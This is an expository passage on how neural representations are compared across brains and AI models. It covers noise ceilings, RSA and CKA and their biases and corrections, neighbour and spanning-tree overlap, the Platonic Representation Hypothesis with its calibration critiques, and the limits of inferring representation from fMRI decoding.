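Noise keeps even a perfect model's score below 1. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) defines the *noise ceiling* as an estimate of the score that the true model would reach. People's matrices differ, so no single matrix can fit them all perfectly. The upper bound is the score of the matrix that best fits the whole sample. For Pearson correlations, this is the average of the participants' matrices after each is rescaled to the same variance. The lower bound is found by averaging the matrices of all participants but one and testing the average on the person left out. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses both bounds in this way, with Spearman correlations.

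The upper bound is too high because the average includes each participant's own noise. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) points out that even if the matrices were pure noise, the bound would be about 1/√*n* for *n* participants. That is 0.13 for the 61 people in its data and 0.5 for four people, the number in the 2008 study.

A model that reaches the noise ceiling performs as well as the data can show, but Schütt and colleagues note that it might fail with more data. They also caution that a result for 92 photographs and four people supports a claim about photographs and people in general only if it would hold for other photographs and other people. Researchers can estimate whether it would by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling their own data. Schütt and colleagues found that resampling people and stimuli at the same time counts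 the measurement noise three times, and they worked out a correction.

Differences in signal quality can also look like differences in representation. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, compared fMRI data from eight people with 37 vision and language models across 360 regions of cortex. Regions where people's matrices agreed with one another tended to have more reliable signals, and agreement among people predicted agreement with vision models (R² = 0.94). So a low score for a region may only mean that the scanner recorded it poorly. But noise can't explain everything, because language models scored near zero or below in early visual cortex, where people agreed with one another most.

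The ceiling depends only on how well one brain predicts another. If everyone's brain responses misplaced the same photographs, a model that made the same errors would reach the ceiling.

### The formula for linear CKA

CKA starts from the same recordings. Let **X** be a table of one network's responses, with a row for each of *n* items and a column for each unit, and let **Y** be the table for the other network, with the same items in the same order. The tables can have different numbers of columns. First subtract from each column its own average, which removes any constant level of activity. The score that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed is then

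CKA(**X**, **Y**) = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of **Y**ᵀ**X** pairs a unit from one network with a unit from the other, and it is far from zero when the two units rise and fall together across the items, or when one rises as the other falls. The numerator is the sum of the squares of these entries. The denominator uses the norms of the corresponding products within each network, so a network compared with itself scores exactly 1 however strong its responses are.

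Kornblith and colleagues use an identity to rewrite CKA's comparison of units as a comparison of items. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in **XX**ᵀ and **YY**ᵀ. These *n*-by-*n* tables contain the dot product of every pair of responses, so they record how alike the items are within each network. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two similarity tables.

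RSA and CKA are closely related. The squared distance between two responses **a** and **b** is |**a**|² + |**b**|² − 2**a**·**b**, so the table of dot products determines all the distances, and the distances determine the centred dot products. The methods differ in how they weight the entries and what they subtract from them before the comparison.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on networks with the same design but different random starting weights. CKA could identify which layers corresponded, whereas several earlier measures could not.

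### What the scores ignore

An *invariance* of a measure is a change to the activations that doesn't change the measure's score. Three small networks illustrate the main ones. Network A has one unit and responds to three items with 0, 1 and 3. Network B has two units, and its responses are A's, doubled and rotated: (0, 0), (1.2, 1.6) and (3.6, 4.8). Network C has one unit and responds with 0, 1 and 10.

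| Pair of items | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First and third | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Second and third | 2 | 4 | 9 |

B's distances are exactly twice A's, so RSA gives 1 with either Pearson or Spearman correlation, and CKA also gives 1. Between A and C, the Pearson correlation of the distances is 0.91, but the Spearman correlation is 1.00 because the distances have the same order in both networks.

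To calculate CKA for A and C, we first subtract each system's average from its values. Multiplying by 3 to clear the fractions, which doesn't affect the score, gives (−4, −1, 5) for A and (−11, −8, 19) for C. Their dot product is 44 + 8 + 95 = 147, and the sums of their squares are 42 and 546, so CKA is 147² / (42 × 546), or 0.94. All three scores are high, even though the second and third items are nine times as far apart as the first and second in C, and only twice as far apart in A. Three distances have only six possible orders, so a Spearman correlation of 1.00 would often occur by chance here.

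Like Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which is RSA with straight-line distances, CKA is unaffected by shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. Reordering the units is a special case of rotation and reflection, so it doesn't affect either score.

RSA has different invariances when it uses the correlation distance, as in the 2008 study. Changing the overall strength of a response or adding the same amount to every unit doesn't affect this distance, but rotating the responses can change it. For example, the responses (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation distance of 1.5. A rotation can take them to (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.41, −0.82, 0.41), which keeps them at right angles and preserves the straight-line distance between them, but reduces their correlation distance to 1.

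Both RSA and CKA are sensitive to stretching along one axis. Suppose we triple the second unit's output in the network that responded to the cat, the dog and the lorry with (1, 1), (1, 4) and (5, 1). The distances between the responses change from 3, 4 and 5 to 9, 4 and 9.8. The original and stretched networks have a Pearson RSA score of only 0.13 and a CKA score of 0.77. Yet if the next layer divides its weights from that unit by three, the two networks will give the same answer to every picture. A low score is therefore poor evidence that two networks represent different things.

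Kornblith and colleagues accept this drawback. A measure that ignored every reversible linear change, including stretches, would give the same score to all networks with at least as many units as items, provided that their responses to the items are linearly independent. They also argue that the relative sizes of different directions in activation space are meaningful, since these sizes tend to be similar across separately trained networks. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) treats the drawback as more serious. It describes raw RSA and CKA as sensitive to factors that make no difference to the task, and cites a comparison across many models in which the two scores correlated at only 0.64.

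Sensitivity to size also means that the features with the most variance dominate the score. *Representation Biases* describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one easy and linear and the other hard and nonlinear. Both features had the same role in the network's output, but one can take up much more of the variance in the layer before the output, so a comparison of that layer would mostly reflect that feature.

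### Noise and task design

Random error pushes responses apart more often than it pulls them together. If the noise in each of *p* voxels has variance *σ*² and is independent from one response to the next, the average measured squared distance is

true squared distance + 2*pσ*²

With 100 voxels and a noise variance of 1, two items that evoke identical responses will appear to be about 200 apart.

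Repeating the measurements lets us remove the bias that noise adds to squared distances. Suppose two pictures evoke the same response in a voxel, but the recorded values are 3 and 1 in the first run and 2 and 3 in the second. The differences are 2 and −1. Their squares are 4 and 1, and because squares are never negative, noise makes their average positive even though the true distance is zero. The *cross-validated* distance instead multiplies the difference from one run by the difference from the other, which here gives −2. Errors in separate runs are independent, so over many repetitions these products average to the true squared distance. When that distance is zero, some of the products must be negative to offset the positive ones.

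Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that the product can be rewritten as a subtraction. For items *x* and *y* in runs 1 and 2, it equals

½[*d*²(*x*₁, *y*₂) + *d*²(*x*₂, *y*₁)] − ½[*d*²(*x*₁, *x*₂) + *d*²(*y*₁, *y*₂)]

The first bracket contains distances between different items, and the second contains distances between repetitions of one item, which reflect only noise. For the recorded values above, the brackets give 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, as before. Caplette and Lippé improve the estimate by including distances between different items within the same run in the first average, which is valid if the items appeared in random order. On recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, their version was slightly more consistent across sessions than the standard one, and in simulations it came closer to the true distances.

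Noise bias is harder to correct in correlation distances. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so two responses that are pure noise have a correlation distance near 1. In recordings over time, this distance starts high before a picture appears and then falls, which wrongly suggests that the brain distinguishes pictures best before they appear. Caplette and Lippé's corrected version starts near zero and rises, but they say that no such correction removes the bias completely.

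The bias does not always affect the final RSA score. Equal noise in every response adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the rank order and the Pearson correlation don't change, apart from random error. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) tested this by simulating voxels and checking how often RSA picked the right model with squared distances and with crossnobis distances. Crossnobis distances are cross-validated and give less weight to noisy voxels and to noise that voxels share. When the noise was independent across voxels, the two picked the right model about equally often, at 63.2% and 62.3%. Crossnobis was better only when the noise was correlated across voxels, which is common in fMRI.

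The order of events in an experiment can distort measured similarities more. fMRI signals drift and respond slowly, so two events a few seconds apart share some of the same fluctuations. Researchers usually estimate each event's response by regression before computing similarities. *Representational structure or task structure?* (Cai, Schuck and colleagues, 2019) shows that this adds structure to the similarity matrix that the brain's responses do not have. *BrainIAK*, which describes a software package for brain imaging, attributes the false structure to slow fluctuations combined with the timing of the task. If a task always shows a key just before a door, their estimated patterns may be related even if the brain's responses to them are not.

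If everyone saw the same sequence, averaging over people does not remove the artefact, because it will appear in every matrix and may even raise the noise ceiling. Random orders and distances computed across separate runs reduce the problem. Cai and colleagues offer a Bayesian method that estimates the similarity structure from the scanner's signal without first estimating a response for each event.

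### Too few items or too few neurons

CKA has a bias of its own when there are many more units than items, as in most brain imaging. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated tables of random numbers, with *n* items and *p* and *q* units. In a rearranged form, it is

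CKA ≈ 1 / √[(1 + (*n* + 1)/*p*)(1 + (*n* + 1)/*q*)]

With 100 items and 10 units on each side, this is 0.09. With 100 items and 10,000 units on each side, it is 0.99.

The similarity tables of two networks with random responses can look alike because of the diagonal, which compares each item with itself. When each response consists of thousands of random numbers, any two responses are almost at right angles, so both tables have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere.

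The usual remedy is a corrected estimate that leaves out the diagonal. Let **K** and **L** be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero. The corrected numerator is

*S*(**K**, **L**) = [Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ + (Σ*K*)(Σ*L*)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2(Σ*k*ᵢ*l*ᵢ)/(*n* − 2)] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

where Σ*K* and Σ*L* are the totals of the two tables and *k*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ are the totals of their *i*th rows. The first term compares matching entries, and the other two do the work of centring. Dividing *S*(**K**, **L**) by the square root of *S*(**K**, **K**) × *S*(**L**, **L**) gives *debiased* CKA, which can be negative and is close to zero for unrelated data. It needs at least four items, so networks A, B and C have no debiased score.

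Murphy and colleagues compared layers of two image-recognition networks with human brain data, both with the images in the right order and with them shuffled. For magnetic recordings, uncorrected CKA was the same in both cases. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher with the images in the right order. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for the real fMRI data. An uncorrected score could therefore suggest a substantial match even when most of it was unrelated to what the person saw.

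The issue also arises in work on language models. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise to a model's representations, or shuffling them, increased uncorrected CKA but not debiased CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a broader remedy, which is to calibrate any similarity score against chance.

Correcting for items still leaves an error in the opposite direction. Electrodes sample only a tiny fraction of a region's neurons, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA then underestimates the similarity. On average, it multiplies the true score by about

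1 / √[(1 + (*γ*₁ − 1)/*Q*₁)(1 + (*γ*₂ − 1)/*Q*₂)]

where *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons and *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two systems' responses occupy. If two regions have identical arrangements with 300 dimensions, and an experimenter records 200 neurons from each, the expected score is about 0.40 instead of 1. The cause is again self-comparison. The denominator of CKA compares each system with itself, so it pairs every neuron with itself, which makes the denominator too large. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves out the repeated neurons as well as the repeated items.

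Even so, some bias remains, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased. They study a related quantity that does have an unbiased estimator. This quantity adds each system's similarity with itself and subtracts twice the similarity between the systems. Because it doesn't divide by anything, it depends on the overall scale of the responses, so a doubled copy such as network B no longer counts as identical to A.

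Xiong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the estimate's error, which shrinks as 1/*M* + 1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂ gets smaller, where *M* is the number of items and *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of neurons from the two systems. With 100 of each, the sum is 0.03. With 10,000 items and 50 neurons from each system, it is about 0.04, so a hundredfold increase in items doesn't make up for halving the neurons. They therefore recommend using similar numbers of items and neurons where practical, and their tests on trained networks and on recordings from two monkeys supported this. The bound does not get worse for more complex items, such as photographs of natural scenes.

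Large recording projects often show each picture only once to fit in more pictures. Xiong and colleagues find that this does not bias the estimate if the noise is independent from neuron to neuron. Noise in real brains is often correlated across neurons, in which case an unbiased estimate requires showing each picture twice.

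## Metric, ordinal and topological matches

Network A responds to three items, *a*, *b* and *c*, with 0, 1 and 3, and network C responds with 0, 1 and 10. The distances between items in the two networks have a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 1.00, because the two coefficients test different grades of second-order resemblance. A *metric* match preserves the ratios of distances, so if one pair of items is twice as far apart as another in one system, it is also twice as far apart in the other. An *ordinal* match preserves only the order of the distances. A *topological* match preserves only which items are neighbours, or which links between items connect the whole set.

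### What each grade ignores

Moving, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either system's responses doesn't affect a metric match. CKA reaches 1 only if all the distances are in proportion. Pearson RSA is slightly less strict, because adding the same amount to every distance doesn't change the correlation. For example, network A's distances of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with the other network's distances of 3, 4 and 5 among the cat, the dog and the lorry, even though A's longest distance is three times its shortest and the other network's is less than twice its shortest.

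An ordinal match also survives any change that keeps the distances in order, such as squaring them all. Spearman RSA tests for it.

Researchers test a topological match in two main ways. For *neighbour overlap*, they list each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both systems, find the share that appears on both lists, and average over the items. For *spanning-tree overlap*, they build a minimum spanning tree for each system by going through the pairs of items from closest to furthest and linking each pair unless existing links already connect it. With *n* items, each tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that the two trees have in common. Both scores can stay the same when some distances change order. The word "topological" is loose here, since in mathematics a topological property must be unchanged by any continuous stretching, and stretching can change which items are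 nearest.

Another network, D, has two units, and its distances are 2 between *a* and *b*, 1 between *b* and *c*, and 2.5 between *a* and *c*. The table compares A with C, with D, and with B, the doubled and rotated copy of A.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Pearson RSA | 1 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Spearman RSA | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Neighbour overlap (*k* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
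| Spanning-tree overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In A, *b* is closer to *a* than to *c*, and in D it is closer to *c*. This reversal lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.5 and changes *b*'s nearest neighbour, but the trees are identical because both link *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. Three items allow only three trees, so two unrelated networks would have the same tree a third of the time.

A perfect metric match guarantees a perfect ordinal match, which guarantees the same neighbours and the same tree. These guarantees do not hold for imperfect matches. For example, A and D have a CKA of 0.80 but differ in which of two items *b* is closer to.

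### How order constrains distance

With enough items, an ordinal match is much stronger than these three suggest. This is why the nonmetric scaling that Shepard introduced in *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962) can work from rank order alone. According to *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes*, he recovered the positions of fifteen points in a plane extremely well from the rank order of the 105 distances between them.

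A small example shows why this works. Items *a* and *c* are at 0 and 3 on a line, which fixes the scale. If *ab* is the shortest distance and *ac* the longest, *b* can be anywhere between 0 and 1.5. With *b* at 1, as in network A, adding a fourth item, *d*, at 1.7 gives the distances *bd*, *ab*, *cd*, *ad*, *bc* and *ac*, from shortest to longest. This order requires *d* to be beyond 1.5, since *d* is closer to *c* than to *a*, and *b* to be beyond 0.75, since *b* is closer to *d* than to *a*. The fourth item therefore halves the range for *b*. It also rules out network C, which would have *b* at 0.3 on this scale and could not reproduce this order wherever *d* is placed.

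Each further item adds more comparisons than unknown positions. Joseph Bennett and William Hays showed that with infinitely many points in a space of fixed dimension, the order of the distances determines everything about their arrangement except its overall size.

Shepard's result depends on the number of dimensions. Kruskal's version of the method starts from arbitrary positions and shifts the points a little at a time to reduce *stress*, a measure of how far the distances depart from the required order. He regarded a stress of 5% as good and 20% as poor. When eleven people judged twenty random shapes, six dimensions were needed to bring the stress below 7% for every person, and the order constrains the points less with each extra dimension. With *n* − 1 dimensions for *n* items, points that are all nearly the same distance apart can produce any order, so the order reveals almost nothing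 about the ratios. Comparisons of large networks often use about a thousand items and layers with thousands of units, so Shepard's result applies to them only if the responses occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has.

### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, give two reasons for discarding some metric detail on purpose. Noise makes the smallest distances unreliable. And once a system can tell two items apart perfectly, moving them further apart cannot help it to distinguish them. Their *topological RSA* therefore transforms each distance *d* before comparing the matrices, using a lower bound *l* and an upper bound *u*:

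- 0 if *d* is at most *l*
- (*d* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*) if *d* is between *l* and *u*
- 1 if *d* is at least *u*

With *l* = 2 and *u* = 6, for example, distances of 1, 4 and 9 become 0, 0.5 and 1. Setting *l* to zero and *u* to the largest distance gives ordinary RSA. As the bounds approach each other, the matrix comes closer to showing only which items are neighbours.

Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate the difference with a figure of eight formed by the responses to forty stimuli. Bending the figure changes many distances but preserves its two holes. Pulling the strands slightly apart where they cross changes few distances but merges the two holes into one. Ordinary dissimilarity matrices group the flat figures together and the bent ones together, whereas matrices with low bounds also distinguish figures whose strands cross from those whose strands don't.

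The researchers then tested whether the transformed matrices could identify brain regions. They had fMRI data from 24 people who saw 62 pictures, and for each of eight visual regions in one person, they looked for the region whose average matrix in the other people was closest. Settings that emphasised neighbours and settings that kept the full geometry did about equally well (p = 0.43). The best setting ignored variation among the closest 40% of pairs and among the furthest 35%. In ten copies of a nine-layer image network, the two kinds of setting also did about equally well when the researchers added little noise, but the full geometry did better with more noise. Much of the metric detail is therefore unnecessary for recognising a region. The test doesn't show whether the region's own processing depends on that detail, because it measured only what an analyst needs to recognise the region.

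### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

How to interpret a prominent claim about large AI models depends on the distinction between metric, ordinal and topological matches. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and larger models supposedly recover more of the reality that casts them.

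Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that did well on a range of other visual tasks resembled one another closely, while the weak ones varied more. The researchers also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures. Language models that more closely matched the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

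They suggest three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and deep networks tend to find simple solutions. They also prove a result about an idealised world, a sequence of discrete events that every kind of sensor records without losing information. Suppose that a model learns to tell which observations occurred close together in time. The dot product of its responses to *a* and *b* then approaches

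PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

plus a constant. *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur close together, and *P*(*a*) and *P*(*b*) are their separate probabilities. If each occurs 10% of the time and they coincide 4% of the time, rather than the 1% expected by chance, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. Since the sensors lose nothing, these probabilities are the same for images and for text, and so are the dot products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels out of the distances, so in this world the image model and the text model would have exactly the same distances.

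That would be a perfect metric match, but the main experiments measured neighbour overlap. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. At a score of 0.16, a picture's ten nearest pictures and its caption's ten nearest captions share 1.6 pairs on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. The models clearly agree to some extent, but most of a picture's neighbours don't match its caption's.

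Real sensors lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption leaves out most of a picture. In line with this, longer and more detailed captions raised the alignment. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have similar arrangements but objects to the idea that they converge to an endpoint. Huh and colleagues locate that endpoint in the probability distribution over events in the world, but it argues that this distribution is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues can answer that the endpoint is the table of PMI values, which a model could reproduce. That claim is clear, but much narrower than the claim that models converge to a model of reality.

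### Calibration against shuffled pairs

Larger models tend to have wider layers, and uncorrected CKA rises with width even when two models' representations are unrelated. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić identify a second source of inflation. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing two 12-layer models this way gives 144 chances of a high score by luck, and comparing two 40-layer models gives 1,600.

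Their remedy works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, *s*.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random one, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, say 200, and sort all 201 scores, including *s*. The threshold *t* is the 191st, so that about 5% of the scores lie above it.
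4. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), or 0 if *s* is below *t*

If a CKA of 0.60 has a threshold of 0.55, the calibrated score is 0.05/0.45, or 0.11. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.012 only falls to 0.15.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs), using 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. CKA's correlation with the language models' ranking by ability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which measures how well one arrangement can be rotated onto another, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.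 A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seemed to agree on which items were neighbours but not on how close they were.

This is strong evidence that much of the apparent global convergence came from the size of the models. It does not show that convergence is limited to neighbourhoods, since the weaker correlation of 0.45 is still above zero. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) goes further and describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap.

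Shuffling the captions changes only which picture goes with which caption, but it lowers the neighbour overlap from 0.16 to about 0.01. Like Laakso and Cottrell's measure, the score depends on a pairing from outside the networks, here from people who wrote captions for the pictures.

### Spanning structure and exact distances

CKA depends on the sizes of the similarities among all the items, whereas neighbour overlap depends only on which items are near each other. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences, using the same 204 pairs of models and a third measure, spanning-tree overlap, which connects all the items but ignores the lengths of the links. After calibration, spanning-tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs.

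You and colleagues take this to show that convergence extends beyond neighbourhoods to global structure. But the tree captures less global structure than this suggests, because the link from each item to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, and these links make up at least half of it. If the pictures formed three well-separated clusters of animals, vehicles and plants, only two of the tree's 1,023 links would run between clusters, so moving the clusters around could change the overlap by at most 0.002. You and colleagues say that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

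To bring distances back in, they gave each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / *τ*)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the distances in the two models, each relative to the 90th percentile of that model's distances. A smaller *τ* demands closer agreement. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when *τ* is 1, 0.39 when it is 0.1, and almost nothing when it is 0.01. The table gives the share of the unweighted, calibrated score that remained.

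| *τ* | Neighbour overlap | Spanning-tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, since a smaller *τ* lowers every weight. You and colleagues therefore also checked whether larger models still scored higher. Within families of language models, the average rank correlation between size and neighbour overlap was 0.91 without weights, 0.74 with *τ* at 1 and 0.29 with *τ* at 0.0001. The trend also flattened when they used cosine similarities instead of distances, and when they compared text with video.

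The distances could still be related despite the steep decline. The figures for neighbour overlap are close to the 86%, 38% and 6% we would get if the gaps between the two logarithms followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.16. On that reading, the two models' distances for a shared neighbour typically differ by about a sixth. Whether that is good agreement depends on how much the distances vary. If nearly all neighbours are about equally far away, unrelated models would do as well. The permutation test can't settle this, because shuffling the captions removes the shared neighbours along with any agreement about their distances. A better baseline would keep the shared neighbours and shuffle only their distances. It would also help to know how closely two training runs of the same model agree, since a *τ* of 0.01 requires agreement to within about 1%.

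### Which grade content needs

Which grade of match matters depends on how a system uses its states. A driver who wants to know whether the tank is fuller than yesterday needs only a gauge that keeps fuel levels in order. To judge whether she can reach a town 200 kilometres away, she also needs the spacing to be right. Shea counts a correspondence only when the system relies on it, so on his view a metric match adds nothing to the content of a network whose later layers respond only to the nearest cluster. Churchland's theory requires a closer match because it ties meaning to distances. The results of You and colleagues suggest that, in his sense, the concepts of image and language models are at best similar.

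Weaker kinds of match allow more differences between representations. Two networks can agree on every item's ten nearest neighbours even if one puts animals next to plants and the other puts them next to vehicles, so long as the clusters are large and well separated. An ordinal match rules out that disagreement but can still allow different spacing, as when people remember the order of several lines by length but exaggerate the differences between them.

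Even a perfect metric match doesn't determine what the states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use a problem from Fodor to make this point against the Platonic hypothesis. If a state usually occurs when a system sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light, it could represent dogs and be wrong about the horse, or represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and be right both times. If two networks confuse the same horses with dogs, their dissimilarity matrices will match for those horses too, which will raise their similarity score whether or not the shared response is an error. Landau and Keren look for the answer in what a state does for the rest of the system, and recommend studying how a model's components use one another's outputs.

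They also suggest that the inflated scores Gröger and colleagues found give Fodor's problem practical consequences. The two problems are separate. Calibration helps establish whether two systems match at all, and Fodor's problem would remain even if they were known to match perfectly.

The clearest example is the idealised world of Huh and colleagues, where the images, the captions and the underlying events all have the same statistics. The image model's distances therefore match all three equally well. If that match alone determined what the model's states represent, they would be no more about the events than about the pictures or the words.

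## From decodable information to representation

Landau and Keren's advice to study what a state does for the rest of the system is hard to follow in a living brain. Brain scans show that a region's activity varies with what a person sees, but not what other regions do with that variation. Many neuroscientists therefore take a shortcut: if a computer can work out from the activity what the person was seeing, they conclude that the activity represents it. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that the principle behind this inference is false. They call it the *decoder's dictum*, and it holds that successful decoding from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what those patterns represent.

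### Five steps from decoding to representation

Suppose people in a scanner look at stripes that tilt left on some trials and right on others. Each trial produces one number per voxel, so it is a point in an activation space with one axis per voxel. A *linear classifier* gives every voxel a weight, adds up the weighted activity, and classifies the trial as left if the total is above a threshold and as right otherwise. Researchers set the weights using some of the trials and test the classifier on the others. If it does better than chance, the activity carries information about the tilt.

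Ritchie and colleagues found that researchers seldom explain why this should also show that the activity represents the tilt, so they reconstructed the argument:

1. Successful decoding shows that the activity contains information about the stimulus.
2. If the activity represents something, there must be some way to decode it, since the rest of the brain has to.
3. A state represents something if it carries information about it in a form that lets the state do that job in the system.
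4. A linear classifier reads the activity in much the same way as the brain does.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode some information, that is good evidence that the activity represents it.

Step 3 is close to Dretske's theory of content, and the argument depends mostly on step 4. A neuron adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough, which is roughly what a linear classifier does. If the classifier can separate two sets of patterns, a single neuron that received the same patterns could too. Neuroscientists don't draw this conclusion from more powerful, nonlinear classifiers. The retina's output contains all the information vision can use, so a powerful enough classifier could probably tell cats from dogs there, but that wouldn't show that the retina represents cats.

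Ritchie and colleagues reject step 4. A linear classifier can be as simple as a neuron and still use information that no neuron uses, because training finds any weighted sum that separates the conditions, whatever makes them differ. They call such classifiers "informationally greedy". Decoding the tilt of stripes is a real example. Neurons in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input, respond to particular tilts, and neurons with the same preference sit together in columns. The columns are smaller than a typical voxel, so the differences between them should mostly average out. Classifiers can still decode tilt from V1, and researchers disagree about why. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more neurons for one tilt than another, neurons across V1's map of the visual field may respond more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze, or the classifier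 may be using responses to the edges of the striped patch. So even where the brain represents the decoded feature, the classifier may be relying on something else.

### Decodable information and used information

The evidence from motion is similar. Most neurons in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion, respond to the direction of movement, whereas fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI, their classifier was right 86% of the time in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. Later work found that V1 and its neighbours, unlike V5/MT+, have a bias in how they respond to different directions, which the classifier could have used. V1 does have some information about motion, since some of its neurons respond to it, but a classifier's accuracy in a region is a poor guide to how involved the region is in processing the feature.

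Decoding can also fail where the information exists. Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI with single-neuron recordings in macaque face patches, small regions that respond to faces. Single neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain distinguished strongly between individual faces. A classifier using fMRI from the same patches could decode which way a face was pointing, but not whose face it was.

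A classifier can miss information that neurons carry, partly because each voxel averages over so many of them. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard estimate in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* that a cube of cortex 3 millimetres across contains about 630,000 neurons. If half of them fire for one face and the other half for another, the average activity is the same for both, and a classifier can't use that voxel to distinguish the faces.

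Williams and colleagues tried to separate the information that people use from the information that is merely present. People judged the shapes of objects during fMRI, and the researchers compared correct trials with incorrect ones. Object category was decodable from early visual areas in both. In the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds to objects, it was decodable only on correct trials, so the information there seems more closely tied to people's answers. But the early areas may still contribute, because the later region gets its input largely from them. If mistakes arise after the early areas, the patterns there will be equally informative on correct and incorrect trials.

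Even an accurate decoder can give the wrong idea of how a system encodes something. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded numbers in binary form from features of their decimal form. A smaller example shows how this can work. Ten units, one for each digit, can represent the numbers from 0 to 9, and four binary digits can represent the same numbers, so that 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001. The last binary digit is 1 for odd numbers, so a weighted sum of the units gives it exactly if the weights are 1 for the units for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and 0 for the rest. Similar sums give the other three digits. One code predicts the other perfectly because there is a systematic mapping between them, even though a binary code doesn't contain decimal digits.

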